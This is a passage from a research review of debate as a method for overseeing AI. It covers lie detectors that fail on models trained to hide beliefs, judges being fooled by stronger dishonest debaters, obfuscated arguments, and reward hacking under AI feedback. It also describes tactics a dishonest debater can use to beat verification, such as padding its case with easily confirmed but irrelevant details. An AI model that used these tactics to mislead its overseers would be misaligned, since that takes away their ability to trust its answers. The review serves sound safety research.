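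Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the hidden belief. A model trained to deny a fact may have learned only to produce the denial.

The researchers then trained 13 models of their own, some of them to believe that the user was male or female and to deny knowing it. They kept only the examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks, and those based on the slightly older Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. Neither figure had to reach 100%, because a model could often answer properly without using the belief.

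Detectors that worked fairly well on models prompted to lie did much worse on these trained models. Three of them used the model's internal activations or the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Their median balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on lies and on honest statements, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model given the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

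Lies may be even harder to identify in debates. A prompt that tells a model to play a role can lead it to adopt the role's beliefs, as Cooney and colleagues note, and then its false statements are not lies. "You are an expert debater" is such a prompt. A debater's private notes may be the best available evidence of whether it is lying, but a model that writes "I need to argue that she is hiding from the ship" has only restated its task, which doesn't show whether it believes the claim.

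Researchers could instead try to give the debater a belief. Cooney and colleagues list what a model was told in training or in its prompt as a separate kind of evidence about what it believes. A false answer key, which could help reveal whether a model is holding back, might also be an easy way to give it a belief. But models may not accept false information that seems implausible, and a debater that has read the whole story has good reason to doubt the key.

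## When the dishonest debater is the stronger one

In most of the experiments so far, copies of one model argued both sides, so both debaters had the same general ability. Irving and colleagues thought debate needed this balance, but did not say how much stronger a dishonest debater would have to be to upset it. The Elo formula gives a rough answer, which we can partly check against a few lopsided matches from the 2024 tournament.

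### The break-even point

Suppose the dishonest debater is *G* rating points stronger than its honest opponent, averaged over the two roles, and let *T* be the average of the two debaters' truth advantages. The honest debater's rating for correct answers is half its truth advantage above its own average. The dishonest debater's rating for incorrect answers is half its truth advantage below its own average. The honest debater is therefore ahead by *T* − *G* points, and its predicted win rate is

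1 / (1 + 10^((*G* − *T*)/400)).

With a truth advantage of 100 points, the honest side wins 64% of debates between equally strong debaters. It wins 50% when the dishonest debater is 100 points stronger, and 36% when the dishonest debater is 200 points stronger.

| Truth advantage | Equal skill | Dishonest side 100 points stronger | 200 points stronger | 300 points stronger | 400 points stronger |
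|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 43% | 30% | 19% | 12% |
| 100 points | 64% | 50% | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| 200 points | 76% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 24% |

The break-even lead always equals the truth advantage, so it varies just as widely. In the self-play debates described earlier, the truth advantage with human judges was 53 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 points for GPT-4-Turbo. To break even, a dishonest opponent would need only a slight lead in the first case and a very large one in the second.

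Randomly assigning sides can hide the problem. If one debater is 200 points stronger and the truth advantage is 100 points, the judge is right 85% of the time when the stronger debater has the correct answer and 36% of the time when the weaker one does. The average is 60%, only slightly below the 64% for evenly matched debaters. An experimenter who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect that the judge usually sides with the stronger debater, even when that debater is wrong.

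### GPT-3.5-Turbo against GPT-4-Turbo

Khan and colleagues published overall ratings of 141 for GPT-4-Turbo and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a gap of 201 points, with both models choosing from 16 drafts. If the truth advantage were 100 points, an honest GPT-3.5-Turbo would win 36% of its debates against a dishonest GPT-4-Turbo. Judges were 76% accurate when GPT-4-Turbo debated itself, which implies a truth advantage of 200 points. With that advantage, the two models would be almost exactly even.

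These figures are illustrative and probably slightly overstate the honest side's chances. Overall ratings come from win rates averaged over both assignments, which understates the gap between unequal debaters. For example, a debater that is 200 points stronger in each role, with a truth advantage of 200, wins 50% of the time with the wrong answer and 91% with the right one. Its average is 70%, which corresponds to an overall lead of about 150 points. Correcting for this lowers GPT-3.5-Turbo's predicted win rate from 36% to 34% if the truth advantage is 100, and from 50% to 41% if it is 200. The truth advantage grew with skill in the tournament, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's was probably smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's, and the average for the pair is probably below 200.

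The ratings also come from model judges, and people may see a different gap.

### The lopsided matches

These two debaters never met in the tournament, where Swiss pairings kept most matches close. In 29 of the 40 matches, neither side won more than 60% of the debates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. A few matches were very uneven, mostly because players could not face the same opponent twice and the closest-ranked opponent left was sometimes far above or below them.

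Khan and colleagues needed separate win rates for correct and incorrect answers to fit their ratings, but the published match results appear to average the two. The published results therefore give only a range for how often a weaker debater won with the correct answer. If its average win rate is *w*, its win rate with the correct answer is at most 2*w*, which it would reach only by losing every debate where it defended the wrong answer. The rate should also be at least *w* if the correct answer was no harder to defend than the wrong one.

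The table shows the five most uneven matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. "Critiques" are criticisms of the debater's argument; a scoring model picked the most helpful one for the debater to use in its revision.

| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Weaker debater's average win rate | Its possible win rate with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | 13.5% | 14–27% |
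| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 drafts | GPT-4-Turbo, 4 drafts and 8 critiques | 17.1% | 17–34% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 drafts | GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | 18.1% | 18–36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | 22.6% | 23–45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | Claude 2.1, 4 drafts and 8 critiques | 27.5% | 28–55% |

In the third match, which is closest to the illustrative one, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost between 64% and 82% of the debates in which it had the correct answer. The Elo formula gives an estimate of about 68% if the truth advantage was 200 points and 74% if it was 100. In each of the first four matches, the weaker debater must have lost more often than it won when defending the truth.

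In the same study's self-play results, judges reached the truth more often when both debaters became more persuasive together. When only the dishonest debater improved enough, the judge was wrong most of the time, even though the honest debater could quote from the same story and the program verified both sides' quotations.

In the fourth match, both debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo. The dishonest copy had sixteen drafts to the honest copy's one, and it won at least 55% of the time. Both copies had the same training, so a difference in honesty training cannot explain the result. But GPT-4-Turbo also selected the drafts, so the dishonest copy's arguments were tailored to the judge.

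The evidence is weaker with other judges. When Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts, the weaker debater's average win rate was below 25% in only the first two matches, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge it was never that low. In the other cases, the weaker debater could in principle have won at least half its debates when it was honest. Weaker judges may miss differences in argument quality. A better judge was more accurate when the debaters were evenly matched, but it may also give a stronger dishonest debater more credit for its skill.

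If debates had no word limits, a dishonest debater could gain rating points just by writing more, without offering better evidence. In a separate tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments received higher ratings based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. They therefore imposed strict word limits in the main experiments.

### Tasks with a small truth advantage

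A small experiment suggests the break-even point can be very low on some tasks. In *Arguing for the Truth*, Gemini 1.5 Pro debated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 25 exam questions from MMLU and 25 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, which come with Wikipedia passages. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged without seeing the passages.

Both models persuaded the judge more often when arguing for the correct answer, but the difference ranged from 19.16 percentage points for Gemini on MMLU to 0.34 for Claude on BoolQ. Between equally strong debaters, 19 percentage points correspond to a truth advantage of about 67 rating points, and 0.34 to about one. On questions like those in BoolQ, a dishonest debater with almost any lead in skill would therefore be more likely to win.

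With so few questions, a few different verdicts would change these figures considerably. The larger figure may also overstate how well an honest debater would do against a committed opponent. On the mathematics and physics questions, debaters sometimes abandoned their assigned answers, and in some debates the dishonest debater admitted its answer was wrong and proposed working out the right answer together. A stronger model that did not concede might need a lead of much less than 67 points.

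### Fact checks that helped the dishonest side

A dishonest debater can also do better without becoming stronger if the judge is given a tool and uses it badly. A researcher tested this with Meta's Llama models by varying how many facts the judge could check.

Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, with a suggested argument for the wrong one. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a country called the Ossene Compact. The correct answer was that it strengthened the economy, because the Compact learned to smelt iron and its rival lost toll revenue.

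Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both able to see the description, debated each question for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not see the description, but it could query another copy of the 70B model, the "oracle", about whether the text supported particular claims from the debate. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each entry in the table covers 318 debates, except the one with 20 questions, which covers 39.

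| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

*Share of debates won by the dishonest side*

The larger judge did worse with two questions available than with none, wrongly siding with the dishonest debater about 30 times instead of 6. The honest side's advantage fell from about 690 rating points to about 390, a bigger change than the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. When one side wins nearly every debate, a few verdicts can change the rating difference a lot, but the increase from 6 errors to 30 is too large to be noise alone. Twenty questions may have removed the problem, since there were no errors in 39 debates, but that result would not be surprising even if the true error rate were 5%.

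The researcher read the debates in which a judge was right without asking the oracle questions but wrong after asking them, and found two main causes. The first was that the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and the oracle called it false. For instance, a judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the right reply was "not addressed". The oracle replied "no", which undermined an honest debater who had the main fact right. Wrong replies of this kind accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors.

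In the other kind of error, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind. A better oracle would fix the first kind of error but not the second, which depends on how the judge chooses questions and reasons. A skilled dishonest debater could encourage the second kind by filling its speeches with details that are easy to confirm but irrelevant to the answer.

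The experiment probably understates how often a good dishonest debater would win. With no checks, the 70B judge sided with the dishonest debater in only 1.9% of debates, which suggests that the wrong answers were easy to spot or that the model defended them poorly. In the blockade question, the correct answer is longer and more specific than the wrong one, so a judge might prefer it without reading a debate. The experiment didn't test this by showing a judge only the answers. The increase in errors is better evidence than the low error rate without checks, because the judges considered the same transcripts with and without the checks.

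### A gap between debaters and judge

In the debates that Engels and colleagues study, the gap in strength is between the judge and the debaters, so their result does not directly test mismatched debaters. For pairs of models 400 Elo points apart, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when looking for hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape.

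In all four games, a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. The researchers recorded one win rate for each pairing of a Guard model with a Houdini model, so the same model played both debaters. Using a stronger Houdini model therefore improved the honest debater as much as the dishonest one.

This helps explain why the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as their general ability rose. Engels and colleagues say flat ratings are expected because debate is adversarial, so each debater's improvement offsets the other's. They call this promising for oversight, and it is as long as the debaters remain matched. But the result cannot show what would happen if only the dishonest debater improved.

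The 51.7% is not especially reassuring even as a result about judges. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other three games, so most of debate's lead over them comes from its higher baseline. The figure is also an extrapolation, because the 13 models in the debates spanned 274 points on the public chatbot ranking (1,103 to 1,377), and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a gap of 400. Those points measure general ability, so they cannot be used in the break-even table either.

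A similar experiment could test mismatched debaters by choosing the honest and dishonest models separately. With 13 models and one fixed judge, this would give 169 pairings, 156 of them between different models. The results would show directly how much stronger a dishonest debater must be to win, and whether the same gap in ability matters equally for weak and strong models.

### When debaters would be unequal in practice

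Many proposals avoid a difference in general ability by using one model for both sides. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes debate training as self-play between two strong AIs, in which a judge's verdict determines a zero-sum reward. Experiments still follow this pattern. Carro and colleagues (2026) varied the judge, from the small open model Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.2, but kept the debaters the same.

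Two copies of a model can still differ in how well they perform their roles. A model may be better at writing convincing solutions than at finding the flaws in them, so the copy defending a wrong answer has an advantage over the copy criticising it. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and adding it changed the judge's macro-F1 score by only +1.4 and −0.2 percentage points. Judges in those pairings also checked solutions much less often once a critic had joined, and treated its objections as testimony to summarise. A weak honest debater may therefore contribute nothing, even against an opponent with the same general ability. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

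Debaters are likely to differ in ability when they are separate models. A developer might want an older model it trusts to argue against a newer one it doesn't. If the newer model defends a wrong answer, this setup makes the honest side the weaker one. A judge's preference for text from its own family of models could widen the gap, whereas in self-play it would help both sides equally. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of this preference in their tournament.

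A person arguing against a model may face an even larger gap. In the 2026 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted AI models were more persuasive than coached elite debaters. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, used a setup closer to debate. Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each anonymised debate. This design can measure the difference in skill, *G*. To find the break-even point, researchers would also need to measure *T*, which requires questions with known answers.

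Outside an experiment, nobody knows which debater is honest, so the operator of a mismatched debate cannot simply give that debater more help. Giving the weaker model more drafts in every debate could reduce the gap in strength, but the operator would first have to measure that gap. The operator could also run each debate twice with the models swapping sides, as Khan and colleagues did to compare debaters, and accept an answer only if it wins both times.

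In the Elo model, the difference in skill then cancels out. If the two verdicts are independent, an answer that wins both times is correct with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−2*T*/400)).

With a truth advantage of 100 points, the two verdicts are correct in 76% of the cases where they agree, however unequal the debaters are. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes that the verdicts are independent, and a real judge may make the same mistake twice. The method also leaves more questions unanswered as the gap in strength between the debaters grows. The two verdicts would agree on 54% of questions if the debaters were equally strong, 40% if the gap were 200 points, and 19% if it were 400.

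## How much computation the honest debater needs

A debater can sometimes quickly write a false argument that an equally able opponent has no practical way to refute, because finding the flaw takes far more computation than writing the argument did. Running the debate twice with the sides swapped can cancel out a difference in skill between the debaters, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to find. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw. Researchers have since looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win.

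### The physics debates

The problem emerged in 2019 and 2020, when Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had human experts debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* in front of judges who knew less physics. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

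The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater split an answer into smaller claims, the opponent objected to one, and the next round was only about that claim. This continued until the judge had something small to decide. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, 5 and 7. Either defence works by itself, but the total counts 5 twice.

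Cross-examination was meant to prevent this. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, and ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy was saved before the claim came under attack, so it can't choose the definition that best avoids the attack. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater learns which part of the argument to attack, and if they aren't, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the human debaters imitated the procedure, for instance by returning to an earlier point in the debate and replaying it from there.

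Cross-examination seemed to help, but the honest side still sometimes could not find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In one debate where Barnes played both sides, the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that one pipe would squirt water farther than another. The honest side had a separate argument based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, but could not find the flaw in the Bernoulli argument. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of these arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

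### A hundred steps, one of them false

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure for other reasons that the answer is wrong, but can only say that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. If the debate must then focus on a single step, the honest debater has to pick one at random and loses 99 times out of 100.

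The judge can't solve this by distrusting all long arguments, because a correct argument with 100 steps looks the same. In that case, it is the dishonest debater who insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Suppose the judge initially thinks that a sound argument and one with a single hidden flaw are equally likely. After checking *k* different steps and finding no mistake, the judge should believe that the argument is sound with probability

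1 / (2 − *k*/100).

One check raises the probability from 50% to 50.3%, 50 checks raise it to 67%, and 89 checks raise it to 90%. Checking 100 steps is still manageable, but if each step needs 100 smaller steps to justify it, and each of those needs another 100, there are a million steps to check.

Barnes and Christiano describe a simple way to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one must be false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Someone unsure about A cannot tell which to attack. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of them false.

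*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Both debaters can use a standard test to quickly show that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into intervals, and asserts that each interval contains none. The honest debater would have to find a factor to know which interval to challenge, and RSA encryption is secure only if this is infeasible for numbers of this kind.

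Cross-examination doesn't help here because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. Its copies can therefore answer every question consistently. For the same reason, letting the honest debater see its opponent's internal activations would not help.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is trustworthy only for arguments small enough to check or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. Experts are often confident because they have seen many similar cases, and they may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

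### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments short enough to write out in full. Alice claims that a computation gives a certain answer, and Bob disputes it. Some steps of the computation may require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The paper assumes that the debaters can predict these judgements, while the judge has to ask people.

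The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Exponential work can double each time the size increases by one, so a problem of size 100 could take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10,000 if the work grew as the square.

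Under the theorem, if a problem takes *T* steps to solve with the help of human judgement, an honest debater can always win using only slightly more than *T* steps (on the order of *T* log *T*). The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The protocol works because Alice has to write out every step. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In this version of cross-examination, the judge can look up individual steps without reading the rest. Each step is simple enough to check, so an honest Bob can find any mistake by going through the whole computation, and a dishonest Alice can no longer rely on claims that neither debater can evaluate. If Bob is the dishonest one, he has to object to a correct step, and the judge's check will show that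 he is wrong.

The theorem is compatible with the 2024 tournament, where GPT-3.5-Turbo lost most of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo when it defended the truth. The tournament judge weighed two complete cases, so a more skilled debater could make the wrong one look better. In the theorem, the judge checks a single step, and a false step fails however much computing power the debater has.

A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement between people. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The number of judgements needed still doesn't depend on the argument's length, as long as small changes in people's answers cannot add up to a large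 change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also formalised this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, with some changes in detail.

The published protocol needs a fixed number of samples of human judgement to settle one objection, but that number is about 20 million, even if the conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual answers. It is this large because the judge has to measure agreement among raters to within about a sixth of a percentage point. The protocol's constants only had to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

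A more basic problem is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that, for a large piece of software, she would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Recursive debate was supposed to make this unnecessary by letting the debaters examine only a small part of a huge argument.

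### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, brings recursion back but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. She is rewarded when she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will change from one round to the next. In the last round, human judgement shows how far off his estimate was.

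In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, whereas here Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities. If neither can find anything, Bob wins. In the 100-step example, Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob gave that step a 99% chance of being true, so he was off by only one percentage point and Alice gains very little. If she obfuscates again by splitting the step into another 100 claims, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point.

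Under the theorem, if Alice is right and can support her answer with a suitable argument, she can earn at least a known minimum reward, whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this strategy requires computation comparable to Alice's.

"Comparable" is accurate only if Alice makes a few subclaims at a time. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, largely because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for 100.

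The protocol can also fail an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her steps are true and Bob is dishonest. He can claim that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. Alice knows he is wrong, but she can't show an error of more than one percentage point on any step. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from one in which a step really is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be true, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% doubt about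 each step can overturn the conclusion. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol errs on the side of safety and rejects the claim.

The protocol's usefulness depends on how many important arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being correct. They suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to be unstable, and use debate for the rest. But some practical questions are also unstable. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate mentions misplaced commas in laws and contracts that cost companies and governments millions. The claim that a contract contains no such mistake is false if even one clause is wrong. For software, Alice might be able to supply overlapping tests, so her case doesn't depend on any single one.

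The guarantee for an honest Bob also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with some wrong answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it. The algorithm that constructs the strategy needs the true answers as it goes along, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot be run". They also had to correct the main theorem, which was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how stability was defined.

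### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* addresses both weaknesses with a simpler protocol, in which Bob does not estimate probabilities. He first uses the structure of Alice's argument and the answers she has given to calculate how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in her subclaims. If it is too sensitive, she loses. Otherwise, the debate continues with a subclaim he picks at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, so he never has to work out which subclaim is false.

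Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding one by picking at random. If his chance is at least 1/*ρ* at every level of the argument, he catches her over *d* levels with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With 99 papers at each of three levels and *ρ* equal to 4, that probability is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would catch her 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer.

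The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the protocol can use people's judgements but has no information about how they reach them. Suppose an argument needs 100 separate steps to be true. For the judge to be right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw, the judge and Bob together must make at least 80 checks. Under these conditions, the honest side has to check most of a fragile argument no matter how able it is, and cleverer rules cannot eliminate the problem of obfuscated arguments.

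The amount the judge has to read is a much smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits a judge must read from the debate and the original problem. If Alice writes out a computation with about a million elementary operations, 23 bits are enough, 20 to identify the operation that Bob disputes and three to check it. But the model assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it cannot show whether an honest debater with limited computing power could find the disputed operation.

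*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover has to convince the judge directly. These protocols have no honest opponent who might be too weak to refute the prover.

### What the theorems leave out

These theorems assume that debaters cannot influence the human judge's answers, so eloquence gives no advantage. Real judges can be swayed by style, and they can also reason badly after the honest debater has pointed out the flaw, as in the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues examined. A mistake like that at the final check could reverse the result of any of these protocols. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their theorem could be extended to judges who are wrong about some questions.

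The theorems also assume that the honest debater will use its winning strategy. If Bob notices a false step but concedes anyway, he loses a debate he could have won. If the dishonest debater is unwilling to try an obfuscated argument, an experiment will make debate look safe. The short arguments in the usual QuALITY debates also leave little room for obfuscation, so high judge accuracy there is weak evidence that judges could handle it.

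Finally, training may never find the honest strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes the strategy easier to find by giving Bob an explicit rule to follow. But the rule requires a precise description of how each conclusion depends on its subclaims, which arguments in ordinary language rarely include. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that, besides a solution to obfuscated arguments, debate needs good human input and guarantees that the debaters explore enough strategies during training.

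## Whether training makes the two sides equal

Hardly any of the language models described so far had practised debating. In the 2018 proposal, the model is trained by debating, and there is a simple argument that this would remove most of the inequality between the two sides. One model argues both sides of thousands of questions and earns a reward whenever the judge picks its answer. Speeches that concede always lose, and committed speeches win more often than half-hearted ones, so the model should learn to stop conceding and commit to its side. It practises defending wrong answers as much as right ones, so it should eventually defend both as well as the evidence allows.

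If the truth advantage is *p* + *d*, where *d* is the part that comes from lying badly or reluctantly and *p* is the rest, training should shrink *d* towards zero and leave *p*. Reluctant liars would then complicate experiments with prompted models but would not threaten debate itself. As *d* shrinks, judge accuracy in self-play falls, so a fall early in training may only mean that the dishonest side has started trying. With a fixed judge, rising accuracy means that the honest side has improved more than the dishonest one.

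The argument holds only if good arguments win more reward than tricks that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The model also has to try strong arguments, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

### Early training on QuALITY

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early attempt at debate training with versions of Claude 2. For each question, the model wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument, and a judge model that could not see the story chose between them. An argument's reward was the judge's log-odds in favour of its answer, so one side gained exactly what the other lost. The researchers also trained the judge on 1,586 questions to pick the correct answer from the two arguments.

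In self-play on 500 other questions, the correct side won 73.1% of debates before the judge's training and 77.7% after 50 steps of it. Each figure averages over all the debaters, from early and late in training, so the improvement came from the judge's training. The debaters did become more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their ratings and judge accuracy. In the Elo model, self-play accuracy depends only on the truth advantage, so training the debaters seems to have helped both sides about equally. When the debaters had unequal ratings, accuracy was much lower, though the drop was smaller with the trained judge.

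In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned to defend wrong answers by first conceding that the correct answer looked right "at first glance" and then claiming that a closer look favoured its own. Training the judge in parallel with the debater stopped this, but the judge's training used the answer key.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a clearer result with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They first fine-tuned it on speeches by the New York University debaters and by GPT-4-Turbo, including speeches for wrong answers. This probably removed much of its reluctance to argue for wrong answers before the main training. They then used a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that compares two outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Both speeches in a pair defended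 the same answer to the same question, and the better one was the one that left the judge more confident in that answer. The model could therefore improve at lying even on questions where the wrong answer nearly always lost.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, then left it unchanged. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate transcripts. In self-play on 433 questions, judge accuracy, which is also the correct side's win rate, averaged about 77% and rose by 4 percentage points during training. At this level, that rise adds about 40 rating points to the truth advantage.

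Results from the same study's consultants, who argue without an opponent, allow a rough estimate of how much training helped each side. The judge accepted a consultant's answer 36% of the time before preference training and 50% after it, while the judge's accuracy showed no trend and averaged 68%. If accuracy was 68% at both points, training raised the win rate of consultants with the correct answer from 54% to 68% and that of consultants with the incorrect answer from 18% to 32%, a gain of 14 percentage points for each.

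The opponent made a difference, but apparently not through refutation. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and could not reply. Accuracy was also 75% when the judge read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case. The difference more likely came from what the models learned to write. Debate training almost doubled the amount of text that debaters quoted from the story, whereas trained consultants quoted 70% less and repeated themselves. Quotations tend to favour the correct answer. The result is therefore encouraging for debate as a training method, but it provides little evidence about whether a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

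The results offer some reassurance about mistaken beliefs. Before preference training, the model would have chosen to defend the wrong answer on about a third of the questions. The correct side still won 65.7% of debates on those questions, compared with 82.5% on the rest. In both groups, verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

### A generator and a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests training on more capable models and without assigned sides. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained learns to exploit errors in those verdicts instead of doing the task.

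One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as both generator and critic. The generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and argues against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the generator's final answer is correct and stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on each debate, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The researchers use the answer key only to measure the results, not for training.

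The critic argues that the solution is wrong, so it argues for a falsehood whenever the solution is correct. At the peak, three-quarters of the solutions were correct, so the critic was on the wrong side in three debates out of four.

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the answer key supplied the reward, which gives an approximate upper limit.

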